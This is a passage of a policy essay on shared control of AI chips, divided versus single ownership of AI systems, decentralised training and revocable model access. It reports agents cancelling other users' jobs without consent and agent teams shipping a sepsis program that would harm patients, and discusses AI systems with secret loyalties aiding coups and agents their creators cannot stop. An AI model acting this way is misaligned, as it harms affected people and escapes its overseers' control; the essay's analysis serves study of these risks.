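The approvers could avoid this deadlock by requiring only four votes out of five to adopt a rule. Aarne and Petrie object that a major state could then be outvoted. Blocking a rule that needs k of n votes takes n − k + 1 votes, which is two in this case, so a state would need at least one ally. Without one, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly in that state, or threaten to do so unless it shared its technology. A general ban on unfair rules would be hard to write precisely enough for a chip to check. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states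 to insist on a veto, though a state that feared another's dominance more than being outvoted might accept majority rule.

The drawback of giving every approver a veto is that the one most tolerant of risk sets the standard. Suppose the five agree on the evidence, but one would ban a kind of training if the chance of disaster exceeded 1%, and the others only if it exceeded 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. If a ban needed all five votes, it wouldn't pass until the risk exceeded 20%. If it needed four votes, the limit would be 10%, and with three it would be 5%. Adding another approver with a veto could raise the limit but never lower it.

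This holds only if chips allow whatever the rules don't forbid. Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, in which chips start with very strict rules that can only be loosened. If loosening them required every approver's signature, the most cautious approver would determine how strict they remained.

### Hardware that both sides could trust

A veto doesn't protect a state if the chip contains a hidden way around it. Aarne and Petrie would have experts from rival states review the hardware together and require a justification for every design choice. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The states would also have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips, so that nobody could secretly build a data centre without the guarantees.

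If joint design proved impossible, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure, which could be either a single one that both accepted or two, one inside the other.

This arrangement should stop either bloc from secretly breaking the rules. But it could also let either bloc disable a device, whoever owned it, since a hidden command that made one processor give a wrong answer would lock the device down.

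### Would states keep to an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to examine whether either would gain by breaking an agreement. Staying in it is worth 1 to each side. Losing an AI race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. The model has three other quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.
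- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 74%.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Breaking the agreement pays if the chance of winning is above |
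|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie based the 10% figure loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher number because their scenario has no international coordination and includes other disasters, such as a war between great powers.

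The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie say that if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, winning could be worth between 2 and 10. If winning is worth 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, even a state with no head start would gain by breaking the agreement. In the model, an agreement is therefore stable only if governments care much more about keeping what they have than about dominating their rivals, or believe the danger is great.

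Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%. They also treat every violation as a complete break and ignore that a state far ahead might slow down to reduce the danger. The model has only two players, so it can't represent a colluding majority.

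Aarne and Petrie also compare binding rules with an agreement in which chips only verify what each side is doing. If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond as soon as it finds out, so the first gains little. Under binding rules, a side that found a way around its chips' restrictions could get further ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. They therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable. Its weakness is that both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, it could set off a sudden and dangerous race.

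### What exists in December 2026

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed ways to govern AI hardware and rated how ready each was. The table gives examples from each of the four categories.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; power monitoring; on-site inspections; closing customers' accounts; export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers; software that checks a chip's location |
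| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; flexHEG; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties' signatures to start a training run; limits built into chips on connecting them in large clusters |

The methods that work now mostly let one government or company watch or exclude others. Shared control of training runs is among the least developed. Ansari found no prototype and no settled answers to basic questions, such as how to choose the signatories or what to do when one doesn't respond. For on-chip mechanisms in general, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years to deploy them widely.

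His ratings come from work published up to April 2026. A newer paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), describes circuits that slow AI work without shutting down the chip. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, reducing one part of the memory system to an eighth of its capacity cut performance by 80% when the model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating text. Slowing another part cut performance during text generation but had little effect on prompt processing. The circuits would be cheap to add, but nobody has yet built them into a chip. The paper leaves open who would be allowed to trigger them. The owner might be able to block a trigger sent from outside, as with a stop signal.

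Location checks are closer to use. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

US lawmakers want these checks mainly to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill that week, but it isn't yet law. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,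 Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) confirms that the bill includes the Chip Security Act.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the on-site audits it allows need only be periodic, so owners could hide evidence unless inspectors came at random or on very short notice. The final text may differ. Nvidia has said privately that tracking is feasible, but Representative Foster says the company never put this in writing, Newsroom America reported.

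A tracking law of this kind would help one government locate chips, but it wouldn't give any other government a say in how the chips' owners use them.

### The objection to remote disabling

Ansari sees the main obstacle to remote disabling as political. A few countries, above all the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and an off-switch would give those countries power over every country that imports the chips. Ansari contrasts this power with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

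*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than technology. It suggests that development banks or other funds subsidise the first governed chips in health systems, farming advice and schools, where adoption would be politically easiest. The argument is convincing for location checks, which need little new technology, but less so for shared control, because nobody has built a system that states could adopt.

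Letting any one approver license a chip would answer part of the objection, since a country would lose its computing only if every approver refused. This protects the approvers, who could license their own chips, but a small country would need at least one of them to remain friendly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, though each might then be outvoted by the others. A government that didn't trust this arrangement could stockpile ordinary chips before the new ones became compulsory.

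## When is one accountable owner better than divided control?

When several parties must sign off on an action, each can blame the others if it happens too late. Some writers think this drawback outweighs the protection against abuse, and want one owner who answers for everything a system does. Others want to divide control among parties that can check one another. Still others distrust both arrangements and want open networks in which nobody can revoke anyone's access.

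### The case for one accountable owner

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recounts Thomas Hobbes's classic argument against dividing power. He thought peace depended on undivided sovereignty, and in *Leviathan* he compared corporations that exercised independent judgment to worms in a man's entrails.

Most AI law and policy rests on a milder version of this idea. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and AI companies' own policies all assume an identifiable developer, deployer or operator who can be held responsible and made to comply. This assumption is harder to apply to agents because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AIs operate and humans own, so that there is always someone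 to hold liable. Ferreira's rule that every agent needs an owner who can shut it down has much the same purpose.

Suppose a job on the universities' cluster starts overwriting East's files at two in the morning. If one organisation owned everything, its duty engineer could stop the job, and East would know whom to hold responsible for the damage. If stopping the job required a signature from West, whose agent started it, the engineer would first have to wake somebody up. By morning, West might blame the model provider, the provider might blame the hosting firm's storage settings, and the firm might blame West. A single owner also wouldn't face checks that block legitimate work, or the vetoes that rival states would demand.

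### The case for dividing control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most serious reason for dividing control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). In the past, people who seized power needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do that work instead. The paper describes three dangers: AI workforces openly loyal to the head of a government or company, AI systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup. Its remedies include making rules against such uses, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest systems.

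If this argument is right, the number of people in a coalition matters as well as the number of principals. The hosting firm's administrator may need a technician's help to attack encrypted memory, and the technician can refuse. If the firm replaces the technician with a robot that follows the administrator's orders, the attack still takes two principals but only one person. Making the owner accountable doesn't solve this problem, because accountability requires someone else strong enough to punish the owner.

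In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) applies similar reasoning to ordinary users. Under Stanger's proposal, people would prove their identity before using dangerous capabilities, and the rest would be open to everyone. Operators would prove what their machines were running without being able to read their users' work. Local institutions would run many connected systems, and users could take their accumulated history from one provider to another. Stanger's example is a county historical society with an AI system for its archives, which has a cap on its computing power and a three-year charter. The system retires when the charter ends unless the society's board votes to renew it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to shut it down.

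In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that "no one entity should be in charge", including a well-behaved AI. He is responding to the claim that safety requires central control. He accepts that the risks are real, but so were some of the threats that governments used to justify taking away people's freedoms, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and he thinks that tradeoff wasn't worth it.

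Cosmos Institute also favours divided power but doubts that local communities can provide it. Someone has to decide who belongs to the community, an organised minority may take over its meetings, and small local models may never match the large ones. It proposes relying on existing institutions instead. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge them more. It cites the irrigation system of Valencia in Spain, where local associations share out the water in each canal and a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. Authority there is divided, but everybody knows who is responsible for what, which partly answers the complaint about blame.

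### The case for networks that nobody can close

Christopher Allen, who co-wrote an early standard for encrypting web traffic, wants people to stop depending on anyone's permission. Writing for Blockchain Commons in June 2026, just after the US government's order led Anthropic to disable two models, he argued that "when a capability depends on someone's approval, it is not a right". Kinder rules would still let someone switch the capability off, so he proposes that people own the model, the hardware and the cryptographic keys, leaving nothing for anyone else to revoke.

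In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that open access may also make AI safer. He says medicine and aviation improved because many people could look for mistakes, whereas only the staff of a few companies can now study the most capable AI systems closely. But he takes the danger of biological weapons and cyberattacks seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough computing power for frontier work. Somebody would have to decide who may use that commons, so his position is closer to divided control than to Allen's position.

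### Who checks the whole system?

Experiments with teams of AI agents provide some evidence on whether divided work leaves nobody responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

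No program could meet both the safety and savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect program would have to treat 27 people to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient across all 100. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

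With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But stronger models don't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17.

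Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team across the five models. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

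Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, or having them report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to both write a document setting out the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level.

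This supports naming a responsible person, but not giving one party total authority. The programmers already shared a workspace and had tools for editing files, so the safety lead seems to have gained a duty rather than a new technical power. Reporting to the manager may have failed because the manager could read the files but not edit them. A hospital or data centre would create a similar situation if it made somebody answerable for a machine they weren't allowed to touch.

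### One agent for everybody or one each

The programmers in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead tested agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. In 77 scenarios, they compared a single coordinator agent acting for every user with a team in which each user had their own agent.

One group of scenarios closely resembles the universities' cluster. Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the maximum possible. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could exchange messages scored 30%, and teams that couldn't scored 7%. Larger teams left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did something during the night, compared with 10% in teams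 of sixteen.

Teams also did worse in the other three settings, but small changes often closed the gap. The table gives results for Opus 5.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team with messages | Change that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value (better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users) |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority (about 97%) |
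| Clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions (95%) |

In the fourth setting, where groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, the coordinator respected one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Letting only a lead place the final order made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts, 47.4% succeeded with this restriction and 45.5% succeeded with no changes. The success rate rose to 73.1% when the software blocked an order until the agent had read all its messages.

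These results show that a team can do well without one party in full control. In the computing scenarios, even leads that could give advice but not control anyone's jobs outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight. However, only the teams seem to have received the extra instructions, so the results don't show that an instructed team beats an equally well-instructed coordinator.

### From simulated agents to institutions

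The coordinator in these scenarios was an unusually trustworthy owner because it had no budget of its own, no reason to favour one researcher and nothing to gain from reading researchers' files. The scores measure how well it used the resource but couldn't reveal abuse of power. For example, a hosting firm that gave its best customer priority might still finish many valuable jobs.

The computing teams also didn't divide authority in the way that separation of duties requires. Every agent could cancel any other agent's jobs, so adding agents gave more of them the same power instead of splitting it. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. A control plane that let agents cancel only their own university's jobs would have prevented this interference, but it might also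 have lowered the group's score, because runs with interference usually scored higher.

Universities also remember who cheated last year, sign contracts and can sue, whereas most of the simulated agents were strangers who met for one task. But Srinivasan and colleagues borrowed the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders and Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, so institutions sharing a cluster may plausibly neglect the system as a whole too. The 59-point gap and the other figures from these experiments can't be expected to carry over to institutions.

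### What decentralised AI can do in 2026

An open network needs models that people can train and run without a large data centre. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet on 330 machines contributed by volunteers, mostly with consumer GPUs. The system split the model into seven stages, and each machine worked on only one. Machines on the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters at a time in the background, so that slow connections didn't delay training.

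The run lasted 40 days, during which the system recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the finished model was nearly as good as a centrally trained one.

Anybody could apply to join, but one company, Pluralis, kept a great deal of control. It ran the program that admitted each machine, checked its software and chose its stage, and it also ran the first and last stages. Only Pluralis's machines combined the averages, because a volunteer who left halfway through would have disrupted the round. The company could therefore have stopped the run by itself. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights, although the company's own services saved the run's checkpoints.

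*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger open run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model. The model's results approach those of centrally trained models of similar size, though the comparison isn't fully controlled. Both projects are still small by industry standards. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s.

Running a finished model across scattered machines is slow because the machines have to wait for one another. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the waiting time to check several guessed words at once, which makes such networks more than 2.5 times as fast. The paper leaves the harder problem of finding an affordable way to verify the work of unknown machines to future research. Without one, a user can't be sure that a stranger's computer ran the right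 model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes training and running a model that no participant ever holds in full. This would let contributors keep a share in a model that none of them could copy and sell. It could also mean that nobody can switch the model off, which Hu and Rong, citing earlier work, call the "No-Off Problem".

### Nobody to address

Regulators normally govern by telling somebody what to do. Hu and Rong argue that this works only if the responsible party can be identified, others can see whether it complies, some authority has jurisdiction over it, and its compliance changes what the system does. Decentralised AI may not meet any one of these conditions. Hu and Rong call it an accountability gap when nobody can identify the responsible party, and an incapacitation gap when that party is known but can't change or stop the system.

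Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a non-AI program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024, a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Sanctions sharply reduced its use because other companies stopped dealing with it. Pressure on the businesses around a network can therefore limit the harm even if no one can turn the network off.

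An algorithmic corporation would fill only the accountability gap. A victim could sue the human owners, but their agents might keep running on other people's machines. Hu and Rong cite Spore.fun, a project whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for protected computing and create new agents. They say even the people who started the agents can't stop them. But a host can still cut an agent's power, so the agent's survival depends on another host being willing to run it.

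Hu and Rong propose putting the limits into the network's own rules. Under one draft standard for Ethereum, a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) holds an agent's payment until an evaluator confirms the work. An agent that fails the check doesn't get paid, and nobody needs to find its owner. The standard isn't in wide use, and it covers only agents that choose a network with those rules.

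Somebody also has to write the rules and certify the hardware. Hu and Rong warn that these people may end up with more power, and less democratic oversight, than the regulators they replace. Hu and Rong therefore want networks to have legitimate authority for their rules, ways for people to challenge and revise those rules, clear explanations of what the networks do, and protection against domination by any one group. But if a network met these conditions, someone could change its rules, so it would no longer be the kind Allen wants.

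### Does revocable access turn a right into a favour?

The suspension that prompted Allen's post shows why people worry about revocable access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

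*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models had been out for three days and that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary let the company restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

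A defender of revocable access could reply that the fault lay in how the government used the power. Many legal rights are revocable. A court can take away somebody's driving licence, but it has to follow a procedure, so the licence is more than a favour. Rules for revoking access to AI could include similar protections:

- **Notice.** Users should at least know that they have lost something. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be training a competing system. The company reversed it after criticism, but nobody can appeal against a restriction they haven't noticed.
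- **Reasons.** The government would have to state the danger specifically enough for somebody to test it. If publishing the details would help attackers, it could give them to an independent reviewer in confidence.
- **Appeal.** The reviewer shouldn't work for whoever made the decision. In June, the same administration both issued the order and approved the partial return.
- **A second signature.** One official could suspend access immediately, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 72 hours unless an independent body signed an extension. Under this rule, Fable 5 would have come back on 15 June unless the government had persuaded that body.

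Advance notice would give attackers more time, as it would have given the Israeli unit that Microsoft cut off. An automatic lapse handles this better because the government can act at once but must then justify continuing. But the lapse could also bring back a dangerous model if a reviewer is slow.

Allen would probably reject all of this, because whoever wrote the protections could remove them. His own remedy, owning the hardware, works for some people. Stanger notes that new home computers can run models with 120 billion parameters, but adds that an agent on such a machine still doesn't belong to the machine's owner if the vendor can rewrite the agent's permissions. Owning the hardware also protects only the owner. Allen doesn't say in his post what should happen when someone uses a model they own to attack a hospital.

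### Who should hold the power to revoke?

If somebody has to hold this power, the companies are the most convenient choice because they already run the machines. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. An overseer the company creates may not change this. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 and eventually gave it more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

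Stanger has the same objection to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on the one that Wall Street firms fund to regulate themselves, though she thinks it would be better than case-by-case government decisions. She also distrusts the government's process for reviewing new models because its tests are classified. She would give the authority to libraries and other civic institutions rather than universities, which depend on AI companies for computing power. She would start with 100 to 150 institutions, at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

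A library board could reasonably decide whether to renew its own archive assistant, but it would be badly placed to judge at short notice whether a new way around a model's safeguards could help somebody make a weapon. Similarly, Cosmos Institute would leave most decisions about using AI to the professions that understand each use, but it thinks governments are needed to protect the weights of the most capable models.

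### Conditions that favour each arrangement

A rough calculation shows when a sole owner is worth the risk. Suppose a power is needed in n emergencies a year, each hour of delay costs h, and getting a second approval takes d extra hours. Dividing the power lowers the yearly chance of abuse by p, and abuse would cost L. Leaving the power with one owner is then better if

n × h × d > p × L.

One engineer at the hosting firm should be able to stop jobs alone if waiting for a second signature would cost more than the abuse it prevents. If there are four emergencies a year and approval delays each response by three hours, at €5,000 an hour, waiting costs €60,000 a year. If a second signature lowers the annual chance of a €2 million abuse by two percentage points, it saves an expected €40,000 a year, so one engineer should be able to act alone. If it lowers the chance by five points, it saves €100,000,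 and the firm should require the signature.

The answer is clearer for the power to read East's records. If the firm needed it once a year, the same delay would cost €15,000, while preventing a two-percentage-point chance of a €10 million leak would save an expected €200,000. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate p precisely, but they show why the same firm might reasonably hold one power alone and share another.

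The calculation can't be used for a coup or a stolen biological weapon design, since no sum of money would make up for either. It also leaves out open networks, where there may be nobody to approve a stop. The table covers all three arrangements.

| Condition | Favours one owner | Favours divided control | Favours an open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes or hours | Days or longer | Slow, or too small to need a stop |
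| Reversibility | Others can undo the owner's decision | A wrong decision would be permanent | Nothing dangerous is released, because nobody can recall it |
| Parties that distrust one another | Few, or all trust the owner | Several, and each can be identified | Many, with no authority they would all accept |
| Ease of leaving | Users can move quickly | Leaving is slow or expensive | Users can run their own copy |

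These conditions can conflict. A leak of patient data happens quickly, which favours one owner, but it can't be undone, which favours divided control. The universities could let one engineer freeze a job that was sending East's records out of the building, since a mistaken freeze would lose only a few hours of computing, but require East's signature before any records are sent out.

Leaving can also become harder over time. When the universities first sign with the hosting firm, they could move elsewhere in a week, and a single owner might suit them well. After three years, they may have thousands of jobs that run only on the firm's system. They should therefore ask for a say in the firm's decisions while they can still leave easily.
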